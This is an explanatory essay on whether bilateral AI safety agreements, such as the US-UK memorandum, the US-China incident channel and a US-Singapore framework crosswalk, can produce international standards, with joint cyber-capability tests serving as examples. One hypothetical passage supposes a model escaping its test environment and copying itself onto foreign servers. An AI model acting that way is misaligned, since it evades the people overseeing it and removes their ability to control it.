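# Can bilateral AI safety arrangements produce internationally aligned standards without wider participation?

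## Bilateral arrangements, technical standards and what counts as alignment

A bilateral arrangement on AI safety is an agreement between two governments, or between their agencies, on how to study, test or control the risks of artificial intelligence. It may be legally binding or only record what the parties intend. An early example is the memorandum that the United Kingdom and the United States agreed on 1 April 2024. Both countries have an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. According to the UK government's summary of the memorandum, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the two institutes intend to develop a shared approach to evaluating models, and the two governments intend to work with others on international standards for safety testing. The British institute is now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American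 one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

In September 2026 two rivals, the United States and China, agreed to continue talks on AI safety and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, as Lim and Kok of *The Straits Times* reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026). A larger group, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ("the Network"), began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US.

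Whether small groups like these can produce internationally aligned standards without wider participation depends heavily on what "standard", "aligned" and "participation" mean.

### What a technical standard is

Electropedia's entry *standard* (2013) defines a standard as a document that a recognised body approves by consensus and that sets out rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. The entry reproduces the definition of the two main international standards bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Standards set the dimensions of A4 paper and shipping containers, for example.

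The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* distinguishes a "standard", which is voluntary, from a "technical regulation", which is mandatory. It uses "conformity assessment" for any procedure that checks whether a product meets either one, such as testing, inspection or certification.

A voluntary standard gains force when a law or a contract relies on it. In the EU, this usually happens through harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request to support a particular law. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a harmonised standard, whoever follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities have to show that the product breaks the law, according to the European Commission's *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes*.

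Testing whether an AI model helps with cyberattacks illustrates the differences between a principle, a law, a standard and a test result. "AI should not assist crime" is a principle because it states an aim but no method. A law might require developers to test whether a model helps with cyberattacks before they release it. A standard would describe the test in enough detail for a stranger to repeat it, and a test result is the outcome of running it on one model on one occasion. The US-China notification proposal is none of these, since it concerns how governments warn each other and does not specify how anyone examines a model.

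Guidance is easy to confuse with a standard. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) advises outside evaluators on how to design, run and debug automated tests, but it leaves the choice of tasks, the number of attempts and much else to them.

### What two countries must fix before they can compare results

In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In one part of the test, the model attacked "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. These figures are comparable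 because the two institutes used the same tasks and the same limit on computing. If each country had tested alone, five things would have had to match for the results to be comparable.

In December 2024, US AISI and UK AISI each tested OpenAI's model o1 on their own cyber challenges. On the American set of 40 public challenges, o1 solved 45% and the best comparison model 35%. The British set had 47 challenges, 32 of them private, and there o1 solved only 36% of the "apprentice"-level tasks, against 46% for the best comparison model. *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, the institutes' joint report, warns that small differences may fall within the margin of error. Part of the reversal could therefore be noise, but nobody can tell how much because the two institutes used different tasks.

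The Network later measured how much the choice of tasks affects results. In its third joint exercise, one model succeeded in about two thirds of its attempts on Intercode, a collection of hacking puzzles, and in about a tenth of its attempts on Cybench, a harder collection. The choice of collection had the largest effect of all the variables the participants examined, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026).

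**Prompts and settings.** The prompt is the written instruction given to the model. The settings include the "temperature", which controls how random the model's output is, and whether the developer's safeguards are on. In the Kimi K3 test, the institutes had the safeguards of the closed American models switched off to measure those models' maximum capabilities. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes the third exercise, in which the UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia started from a shared baseline with a temperature of 0.7 and ten attempts per task. They then changed one thing at a time. New prompts had no significant effect, while a higher temperature worsened one model's results and barely changed the other's.

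Identical settings can therefore put some models at a disadvantage. Under the Network's guide, scoring should always be the same, but prompts may vary between models when the aim is to find out the most that each can do. A standard for the cyber test might have to specify how testers choose a prompt but not the prompt's wording.

**Tools and computing.** A model that attacks a network needs software tools, such as a command line. In the third exercise, removing a single tool made no significant difference to success, because the models found simple workarounds. The computing budget can matter far more. Evaluators count it in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured cyber tasks by how long they would take a person. When the budget per task rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of task that the best models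 could complete with 80% reliability rose from about 2 hours to about 14. No model the institute tested finished "The Last Ones" on fewer than 30 million tokens. A country that stopped its test at 2.5 million would therefore have found every model incapable of the full attack, while one that allowed 100 million, the limit for Kimi K3, would have found several that could complete it.

Differences also arise from the testing software. In its first exercise, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran the same model on two platforms, Inspect and Moonshot (unrelated to the Chinese company), partly to see how well the two could work together.

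The same test runs can give different results depending on how they are scored. Kimi K3 made ten attempts on the simulated network and completed the attack once. It scores 53% based on the average number of steps completed and 10% based on completed attacks, and it passes if one success in ten is enough. Such inconsistency between attempts is not rare. In the third Network exercise, 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks were ones that the same model solved on some attempts and failed on others.

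UK AISI and CAISI compared Kimi K3 with other models but did not set a score at which a model becomes too dangerous to release. Suppose one country restricts any model that completes the attack at least once in ten attempts, and another restricts only those that complete it at least five times. Kimi K3 would then be restricted in the first country but not in the second, even though both accept the same test results. The strongest models, which succeeded in six and seven attempts out of ten, would be restricted in both. The choice of threshold depends on how much risk a society is willing to accept, so better measurement will not settle which country is right.

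### Five levels of alignment

Two countries can agree on some of these matters and leave the rest open. The following scale runs from least to most agreement.

| Level | What the countries share | In the cyber test |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Shared vocabulary | The same terms with the same meanings | Both mean the same thing by "attempt" and "safeguard" |
| 2. Mapped requirements | A crosswalk, meaning a table that maps the requirements of one framework onto those of another | A developer can see which parts of one country's test also answer the other's rules |
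| 3. Common test methods | The same tasks, settings, tools and scoring | Both get the same score for the same model, within the margin of error |
| 4. Mutual acceptance of results | Reliance on each other's tests | A model tested in one country needs no second test in the other |
| 5. Same thresholds and duties | The same pass mark and the same consequences | Both countries restrict the same models |

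Even the lowest level takes work. The Network's guide uses "evaluation" to mean a set of tasks, but according to a footnote, others call this a "benchmark" and use "evaluation" for the whole activity of testing. The joint test of Kimi K3 reached level 3, but only for one model on one occasion. It does not show whether either government would rely on a test that the other had run alone, which level 4 requires.

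Countries can also skip a level, for example by reaching level 4 without level 3. Under the World Trade Organization agreement, members must accept the results of each other's conformity assessments whenever possible, even where the procedures differ, provided they are satisfied that the foreign procedure gives equivalent assurance. Conversely, two legislatures could copy the same pass mark into law and then test for it in incompatible ways. Calling two countries "aligned" therefore conveys little unless one names the level. The same scale can be applied to a memorandum, a banking rule or an EU regulation.

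People often use harmonisation, mutual recognition and compatibility interchangeably, but the terms belong at different places on the scale. Harmonisation means that countries adopt the same standard or rule, which may cover only the test method (level 3) or extend to duties (level 5). Mutual recognition means that countries accept each other's tests or certificates, whether or not their rules are identical (level 4). Compatibility means only that their requirements do not conflict, so one product can satisfy both sets, but each country still makes its own check. A crosswalk (level 2) usually achieves only compatibility.

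Compatible standards may also fail to protect people. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), which scores countries on their governance of AI, warns that global interoperability could develop around technical compatibility and market access, without common safeguards for people. For example, two countries with compatible cyber tests might both set the threshold for action too high to stop anything.

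Fragmentation is the opposite of alignment. It occurs when standards conflict or duplicate each other, so that meeting one does not help to meet another. Standards can differ without being fragmented, as when two governments use different cyber tests but accept each other's results.

### Who takes part, and when

"Wider participation" can mean including other states or including groups outside government, such as firms, researchers, unions and civil society. An institution can be open to one and closed to the other. The Network includes well over two countries, but its members are governments or government bodies. The committee that writes European standards for the EU's AI Act includes experts from industry, academia and civil society, but they join through Europe's national standards bodies. A bilateral arrangement could likewise consult dozens of companies without admitting another state.

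Taking part in drafting also differs from adopting the result. Kenya helped to draft when it wrote ten fraud tasks for the Network's third exercise, whereas a country that ran those tasks a year later would only be adopting them. *Global Index on Responsible AI* raises the possibility that countries of the Global South will be left to adopt standards that they had little power to shape. Countries outside the drafting group may also not adopt a standard at all. A standard that a group of powerful states agrees on and many outsiders resist is known as a club standard. Consultation falls between drafting and adoption. Standards bodies that accept the World Trade Organization code of good practice must allow at least 60 days for comments on a draft, but commenting gives much less influence than a seat on the committee.

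Whether bilateral arrangements can produce internationally aligned standards without wider participation depends on what participation means. If it includes adoption, the answer is no by definition, because a standard that only two countries use is not international. If it means only drafting, it is an empirical question whether other countries will adopt standards they did not write. The answer also depends on the level of alignment. Two governments with capable laboratories can write a common test method by themselves, and others can then copy it, but the same thresholds and duties will apply elsewhere only if each additional country changes its own rules.

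Trade law has a stricter test for what counts as international. The WTO agreement defines an "international body" as one whose membership is open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members. A committee of two governments does not meet this definition, however many countries later use its work. This matters because members must normally base their technical regulations on relevant international standards where these exist. The agreement covers products but not services, so it is uncertain how far it applies to AI models.

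### The two claims and the evidence

Critics say that bilateral agreements and regional blocs have weakened the coordination and openness of international rules. The World Internet Conference makes this argument in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being* (2025), which favours a system centred on the United Nations. According to *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws* (2026), the same AI system may count as low risk in one jurisdiction and high risk in another if technical standards are not harmonised, and its developer then pays for duplicate assessments.

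Defenders answer that standards can start with a few parties. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes safety institutes building on their existing memoranda, agreeing on the best way to run an evaluation and writing it into domestic rules, which makes it a standard. Having fewer parties also keeps an agreement responsive and flexible, and others can join later, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues for a treaty led by the United States and China.

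Several kinds of evidence bear on these claims, and each has a gap. The texts of agreements show what governments promised, which their agencies may not have carried out. Joint tests show what the agencies can do together, but not whether a third country will trust the result. The membership lists of standards bodies show who could take part in drafting, but not who will adopt the standards. Theories of how standards spread predict when outsiders will follow, under conditions that AI may not meet. Older industries such as banking and medicines have records long enough to show whether outsiders did follow, but those industries change more slowly than AI. In December 2024 UK AISI and its American partner were testing models on separate hacking challenges, and by July 2026 they were using an entire simulated network, which four publicly released models had already beaten.

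## What the bilateral AI agreements say

### The US-UK memorandum of 2024

The British and American institutes were less than six months old when their governments agreed the memorandum of 1 April 2024. The UK government published a summary of its key elements, in which most undertakings begin "the Institutes intend to". Governments use "intend" in such documents to avoid creating a legal duty, so neither side would have had a legal remedy if the other had stopped cooperating.

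| Subject | What the partners undertook | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Research programme | To develop an "interoperable" programme of work and approach to safety research | Intention; the summary does not define "interoperable" |
| Evaluations | To develop a shared approach to testing models, including methods, infrastructure and processes | Intention, with no deadline |
| Joint test | To perform at least one on a publicly accessible model | Intention, but with a number attached |
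| Technical research | To advance international scientific knowledge and make it easier to align policy | Intention, with no measure of success |
| Staff exchange | To explore it | Intention to explore only |
| Information | To share it across the breadth of the institutes' work | Subject to national laws and to contracts |
| Other countries | To develop similar collaborations, and to work with other governments on international standards for safety testing | A stated commitment and an intention; the summary names no country or standards body |

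Only the clause on a joint test sets a target that an outsider can check, and the target is modest. The institutes promised to test a publicly accessible model, which they could have done without a developer's help. They went further when they tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024, and again when they ran a shared cyber test of Kimi K3 in July 2026.

The condition attached to sharing information matters because contracts with developers can restrict what the institutes share. If a developer gives the British institute early access to a model under a contract that forbids passing the results to a foreign government, the institute may be unable to tell its American partner anything about that model, regardless of the memorandum's terms on sharing. How closely the two institutes can align therefore depends partly on companies that are not parties to the agreement.

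The published summary mentions third countries only at the end. It gives other governments no part in drafting the shared approach to evaluation, and it mentions no role for unions, civil society or researchers outside government. The full memorandum may contain more detail, but the summary treats wider participation as something to develop later.

Both institutes have since changed their names and part of their purpose. In February 2025 the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks, crime and the use of AI to develop chemical or biological weapons, and not on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned the American institute into CAISI, which still tests models for national security risks and makes voluntary agreements with developers. The department also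 told CAISI to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and to help ensure American dominance of international AI standards.

These changes affected the two halves of the memorandum differently. Cyber testing suits both new mandates, and the institutes have continued it. The promise to work with other governments on international standards is harder to reconcile with the American aim of dominance. American officials could still pursue both by persuading other countries to adopt American methods, but those countries would be adopting standards they had not helped to draft.

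In September 2025 the two governments restated the partnership in their Technology Prosperity Deal, a non-binding memorandum that also covers nuclear energy and quantum computing. They said the institutes would work towards best practices in measurement and standards development for AI models, and exchange staff. Three months later, according to press reports, Washington suspended work on the deal because of trade disputes. The test of Kimi K3 still went ahead the following summer, so cooperation between the institutes seems to have survived both the changes of government in the two countries and the suspension of work on the deal.

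### Agreements with Singapore, Japan and South Korea

The similar collaborations with other countries that the memorandum promised soon followed. In May 2024 the UK and Canada announced a partnership between their AI safety institutes. In November 2024 the UK and Singapore signed a memorandum of cooperation in London. They announced that their institutes would do research together and work towards shared policies, standards and guidance. This goes slightly further than the US-UK summary, which mentioned shared standards only as a subject for talks with others. Like the US and UK, they set no test, date or pass mark.

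In October 2025, the United States made technology deals with Japan and South Korea. Each deal pairs CAISI with the other country's AI safety institute, in wording close to that of the British deal a month earlier. A bilateral text can therefore spread quickly once one government has a template. These deals express an intention to cooperate on measurement but leave the method open.

Separate pairs can also adopt different tests. If the UK agrees one cyber test with the United States and a different one with Singapore, the British institute has to run both, and American and Singaporean results still cannot be compared. The number of agreements needed also grows quickly with membership. The Network has ten members, so covering every pair would take 45 agreements. Pairs can avoid incompatible tests if they all adopt the same method, but then somebody has to write one that suits them all.

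### What a crosswalk aligns

The most technical product of these bilateral relationships is a crosswalk between a US and a Singaporean framework for managing AI risks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published it in October 2023, before any of the memoranda.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. It groups their tasks under four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and divides each function into numbered outcomes. Singapore's AI Verify is a testing framework with its own software. A company answers questions about its procedures under eleven principles, such as transparency and accountability, and for some principles it also runs tests on the model. The crosswalk shows which parts of AI Verify correspond to which NIST outcomes.

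Fairness is a good example because both frameworks cover it. Set side by side, as in a row of a crosswalk, the two requirements look like this:

| | NIST framework, outcome "Measure 2.11" | AI Verify, principle of fairness |
|---|---|---|
| What the organisation must do | Evaluate fairness and bias, and document the results | Document its procedures for fairness, and test the model for differences between groups |
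| How it measures | In any way that suits the use | With one of the measures in the software, which the company selects |
| What counts as a pass | Not specified | Not specified; the company judges whether a difference is acceptable |
| What the other country's authorities must accept | Nothing | Nothing |

In an invented example, a bank uses a model to decide on loans. Two hundred women and two hundred men apply, and 100 people in each group would repay. The model approves 80 of the women who would repay and 10 of those who would not. It approves 90 of the men who would repay and none of those who would not. Each group therefore gets 90 loans, an approval rate of 45%, but the model wrongly rejects 20% of the creditworthy women and only 10% of the creditworthy men.

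A bank that follows AI Verify might choose to compare wrongful rejections, find a gap of ten percentage points and record it. Because the bank has evaluated fairness and documented the results, under the crosswalk it can use the same record as evidence for NIST's outcome instead of preparing a second set of documents.

A second bank with the same model might start from the NIST framework, compare approval rates and find no gap. It too would have evaluated fairness and documented the results, so both banks can place their findings in the same row, even though only the first found that the model disadvantages women. The row aligns the subject that each bank must examine, but leaves open the method, the acceptable gap and whether either government would rely on the other's results.

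A crosswalk therefore reaches level 2 on the scale, mapped requirements. However, either agency can revise its framework alone, and somebody then has to redo the mapping. A crosswalk is more open to other countries than a memorandum, because any country can map its own framework onto a published one without asking permission. NIST made two such documents with Japan in 2024. The first compared the terms in the two countries' guidance, which corresponds to level 1, and the second compared the requirements, which corresponds to level 2.

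### The United States and China, May to September 2026

Britain and Singapore approached the United States as partners, whereas China and the United States began as rivals. The US-China talks on AI advanced from one meeting of the two countries' leaders to the next.

When President Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, he and President Xi Jinping agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, said the meeting had helped bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, with contributions from American specialists and others, was less confident and discussed the "uncertain promise" of the newly announced channels for consultation.

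The plan for official talks on AI became public on 21 July. Four days earlier, at a conference in Shanghai, China had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them in the Global South (Asia Times, 2026). China therefore entered the bilateral talks with a wider group of partners already in place. Chinese state media and commentators linked the two events and said that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing ground.

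China and the United States held a first exchange on AI in September, during their eighth round of trade talks. China's commerce ministry called it the first dialogue on AI under the mechanism for trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials had discussed AI once before, in Geneva in May 2024, under President Joe Biden. The experts Lim and Kok consulted saw room for cooperation on cybersecurity and crisis management, despite accusations that Chinese companies had stolen American AI technology.

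Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reported that on 24 September, during Xi's state visit to Washington, Trump did not expect any move towards guardrails. He said of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that China's position was the same. Late on 25 September, after the visit, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for the two governments to communicate about AI incidents.

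The U.S. and Chinese governments each published their own version of the agreement, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both. The versions are two or three sentences long and almost identical. In the American version, the countries set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", whose next exchange will take place "by November 2026", while in the Chinese version it is an "AI Dialogue" and the exchange will take place "in November 2026".

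The Trump administration prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence". The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese statement kept the usual one. The difference could be a matter of political taste, since both sides evidently mean the same technology, but it could still cause trouble in an emergency. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, so an official who took "SI incident" literally might report almost nothing. The two governments have not yet shown that they have reached level 1, a shared vocabulary.

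### What the incident channel leaves open

An incident channel is useful only if both sides know when to use it. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would have to tell the other. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes (2026) reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

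*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US-China AI dialogue in November will discuss") describes fairly precisely what was missing. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, wrote it after talking to people involved on both sides, one of them connected with the Chinese negotiating team. It proposes that the two countries first agree on how to classify and grade risks, including which situations count as a major risk and which behaviour by a model counts as a serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents a country must report, how soon, with what information, and what follows if it fails to report.

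If a Chinese company's model escaped from its test environment and copied itself onto rented servers in Malaysia, it would be unclear under the September texts whether China had to tell the United States. If the two governments adopted the Chinese proposal, the escape might fall into a defined grade, which might carry a reporting deadline of, say, 24 hours. Such a rule would give both countries the same threshold and the same duty to report. That would put them at level 5 on this one narrow matter, even without a common method for testing models.

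Malaysia would learn nothing from such a channel unless one of the two parties told it. The Chinese commentary also raises this problem and calls for more countries to be heard in the discussion, because the public everywhere will bear the consequences of failures. It also reports that Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, suggested his state could build trust and institutions with China first if Washington moves slowly.

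China's government says it wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI globally and regards talks with the United States as one path among others, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The foreign ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, gave this answer on 28 September when a journalist asked whether the dialogue with the United States would be a sufficient framework. Trump rejected global regulation of AI when he met Xi in November, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported. If the dialogue ever produces a standard, these positions give the two governments reason to disagree about whether to take it to the United Nations.

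### The Shenzhen summit and its "minimum guardrails"

American expectations for November were higher than they had been in September. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the closest the US-China track has come to the subject of the US-UK memorandum. But exchanging practices does not commit either side to adopt them, and Bessent warned in the same speech that the two countries' approaches would not always converge.

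Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that they thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI, but "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he opposed strong AI regulation and would not allow it. Developers and testers cannot follow a guardrail that has not been defined. Depending on who defines it, "minimum" could mean a ban on AI control of nuclear weapons, a compulsory cyber test before release, or only the incident channel that the two countries had already announced.

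Bessent gave one example of substance the next day, when he said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This looks broader than the understanding Xi reached with Biden in November 2024, which concerned the decision to use nuclear weapons. Its scope is uncertain, though, because Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions". A drone that selects one vehicle as a target, for example, makes a military decision but does not start a major operation. Even on the narrower reading, the agreement states a principle, and to check compliance, inspectors would need to know what a human has to do, and with how much time and information.

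It is also unclear whether the dialogue has met since September. On 8 October a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the new mechanism would hold its first meeting, and the spokesperson referred the question to the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* ("When will the US-China AI dialogue hold its first meeting?"). Accounts of the Shenzhen summit describe a conversation about AI between the two leaders but no session of the dialogue. On 24 November, after the summit, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the US-China AI dialogue discuss next?") still described the next round as set for that month. The September exchange within the trade talks is therefore the only confirmed session.

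The San Francisco Declaration of November 2026 is another agreement among a small group of countries, but it covers supply chains. Governments can honour a supply-chain pact and still test AI models in incompatible ways, so the declaration does not belong on the scale. It is part of AI trade policy, where the United States was moving away from China in the same weeks. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US government tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced AI chips.

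### Whether any of these texts contains a technical standard

| Text | Highest level in view | What it settles | Place for other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-UK memorandum, 2024 | 3, common test methods | That the institutes will try to develop them | Similar agreements later, and joint work on international standards |
| UK-Singapore memorandum, 2024 | 3, common test methods, as part of shared standards and guidance | That the institutes will work towards them | Through other agreements and the Network |
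| US deals with Japan and South Korea, 2025 | 3, common test methods | That the institutes will work towards best practices in measurement | Through separate deals |
| US-Singapore crosswalk, 2023 | 2, mapped requirements | Which requirements correspond | Any country can map its own framework |
| US-China statements, September 2026 | 1, shared vocabulary, not yet reached | That a dialogue and a channel will exist | None stated; China favours the United Nations |
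| San Francisco Declaration, 2026 | None | Matters of supply | Outside the scale |

None of these texts is a technical standard. The memoranda and statements do not specify which tasks a tester should run or how to score them. The crosswalk comes closest because agencies with technical expertise published it for repeated use, but it adds no requirements to the two frameworks it connects.

Defenders of these agreements can reply that nobody meant them to contain standards. On this view, before setting standards, governments need to get used to working together and have people who can test models. The US-UK text supports this reading, since the partners described it as a basis to build upon, "with a view to increasing alignment over time". Setting standards later also makes technical sense, because the institutes' joint tests showed that the choice of tasks and the computing budget can change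 a result completely. Governments that had fixed a standard in April 2024 would have done so before they knew this.

In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue similarly that the United States and China need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. Officials who have never spoken may not believe an alert, however well a document defines it. This argument is strong for an incident channel, because the channel's value depends on whether the person who answers trusts the person who calls.

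The record of the American and British institutes partly supports the argument. They moved from separate cyber tasks in December 2024 to a shared test in July 2026 without a binding agreement. But their countries are allies that have exchanged intelligence for decades, and the test still came 27 months after the memorandum. The United States and China start with much less trust, and they held three summits in seven months without defining what counts as an incident.

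Building capacity first also has drawbacks. None of the published texts sets a deadline for turning cooperation into a standard, and the partners' aims can change in the meantime, as they did when the US Commerce Department added American dominance of international standards to its institute's responsibilities. Working together builds trust between two institutes, but a third country that has seen neither their tasks nor their data would need its own reasons to accept the results.

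It is fairer to judge the trust-first argument by whether each new text is more specific than the last. The US-China track went from no guardrails in September to undefined ones in November. In the Caixin article, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposes that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Even an agreed definition of a reportable incident there would be more specific than anything they have published so far.

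## Theories of when standards set by a few countries spread or split

### The fragmentation argument

If two governments did write a technical standard together, other countries could adopt it, ignore it or write one of their own. Critics of bilateral arrangements fear the last of these. Their argument has four premises:

1. The few states that write a standard write it to suit themselves.
2. Outsiders bear the cost of adapting to it.
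3. Some outsiders have a large enough market, or enough political will, to write a rival.
4. Once rival standards exist, they persist.

The World Internet Conference, based in Beijing, blames bilateral agreements and "small cliques" for weakening common rules in a report dated November 2025, which appeared online as a preprint in November 2026. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work on the report. Contributors included Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and academics from Britain, Germany, Brazil and Russia, but everyone in the writing group came from a Chinese institution or the Conference. The passage on bilateral agreements gives no examples and cites no evidence, and its conclusion matches China's official preference for the United Nations. The charge may still be true, but its premises need testing on other evidence.

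Governments have a reason to write standards that suit themselves. All countries may gain from having a single standard, but each would prefer the one closest to its existing rules, because the others then have to do the changing. Whoever writes the standard first has an advantage, which helps explain why the United States aims to dominate AI standards. How far self-interest can shape a standard depends on what the standard covers. A government would struggle to tilt the scoring of a simulated cyberattack in its own favour, but it can easily choose which risks are tested. A British-American method for testing cyber capabilities is of little use to a government that worries mainly about chatbots giving wrong medical advice in Swahili.

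The cost to outsiders varies more than the critics suggest. According to the World Internet Conference, when developed countries are first to set standards and build evaluation systems, latecomers pay more to comply and participate. Demanding tests also need computing power, and relative to income per head, African countries often pay 10 to 30 times as much as developed countries for the necessary chips. But a country that copies a published test avoids the expense of designing its own, and most countries have no AI test in law that a foreign method would replace. By contrast, a single world standard for electric plugs would require most countries to replace the sockets in every building. Adapting to a foreign AI standard becomes expensive once a country has its own law, its own testing laboratories and companies that have adjusted to both.

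Few countries can write a rival standard that others will follow. Daniel Drezner, a political scientist at Tufts University, argued in a 2007 essay for the online magazine Cato Unbound that governments with large markets set the rules and the rest follow. He counted two such powers at the time, the United States and the European Union, and China's market has since grown large enough to make it a third. According to UN figures repeated by the World Internet Conference, 118 of the 193 UN member states took no part in any of seven prominent initiatives on AI governance. Most of these states are in the Global South, and hardly any could support a rival standard alone, but they can choose whose standard to follow. China's AI partnerships with 28 countries give it potential followers, and one large outsider is enough for the critics' argument to work.

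Rival standards can last for a long time. The United States and the European Union adopted different rules for genetically modified crops, and each promoted its own in friendly international bodies. Drezner found that neither changed the other's position and that the rest of the world split between the two sets of rules. By contrast, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) point out in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* that a global tariff agreement and many regional and bilateral trade treaties eventually came together in the World Trade Organization, although this took decades.

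In a later contribution to Cato Unbound (2007), Drezner described two possible outcomes of competition between international organisations. Each organisation might improve to avoid losing powerful members to the other. Alternatively, there might be a "tragedy of the institutional commons", which is more likely when cooperation among like-minded countries is not enough to solve the problem. AI safety could be such a case, since a dangerous model released in one country can do harm in every country.

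The fragmentation argument is therefore strong only where adapting is expensive and at least one large outsider objects. Outsiders who can adapt to a standard cheaply have no reason to write a rival, however few countries wrote the original. Even the critics' own proposals rely partly on a small group moving first. The World Internet Conference, for example, recommends that major economies "take the lead" in recognising each other's test results in high-risk areas.

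### Drezner's four outcomes

Drezner developed his theory in *All Politics Is Global* (2007), partly in answer to the idea of a "race to the bottom", in which companies move to wherever rules are weakest and so force governments everywhere to lower their standards. Drezner objected that rules on data privacy and genetically modified food had hardly converged. A theory in which globalisation always pushes countries together cannot explain why they agree on some subjects and not others.

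His own explanation begins with the great powers, which he defines by the size of their markets. They agree when the benefits of a common standard exceed their adjustment costs, meaning the economic and political costs of changing existing rules. In a review of the book, the Carnegie Council quotes his central claim that a "bargaining core" among the great powers is both necessary and sufficient for effective global governance. A bargaining core exists when there is at least one standard that every great power prefers to no agreement.

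Other countries' interests then affect the form of the outcome. Milton Mueller, an internet governance scholar, set out the four possible forms in a 2007 critical review for the Internet Governance Project, a research group.

| Outcome | Great powers | Other countries | Drezner's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standards | Agree | Do not strongly object | Technical management of the internet |
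| Club standards | Agree | Many resist | Financial rules after the crises of the 1990s |
| Rival standards | Disagree | Line up behind one power or another | Genetically modified crops |
| Sham standards | Disagree | Have widely differing interests | Regulation of internet content |

A club standard depends on the choice of forum. After the financial crises of the 1990s, the United States and the European Union wanted stricter financial rules than many developing countries did. They worked through a small body, the Financial Stability Forum, because the larger financial institutions had strong traditions of consensus. Drezner calls this "forum shopping". He accepts that weaker states can block action in universal organisations, but says the effect is marginal because powerful states can go elsewhere. When the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, got in the way of their plans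 for the internet, the Americans and Europeans created a private body, ICANN, to manage domain names.

A sham standard is a principle that governments agree on but nobody can enforce. Drezner's example is the right to free expression in Article 19 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, as applied to the internet. Mueller disliked seeing Article 19 in this category but conceded that Drezner was right about its effectiveness.

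Adjustment costs are highest where people cannot easily leave their industry. A farmer whose land and equipment suit one crop will fight a new rule harder than an investor who can move money elsewhere. Drezner therefore expects the least agreement on land, labour, consumer products and mature industries. AI only partly fits this pattern, because developers can move software and staff across borders but not data centres, and they have plenty of money for lobbying. The theory suggests that agreement will become harder as companies build their products around national rules, which is a reason to agree on standards early.

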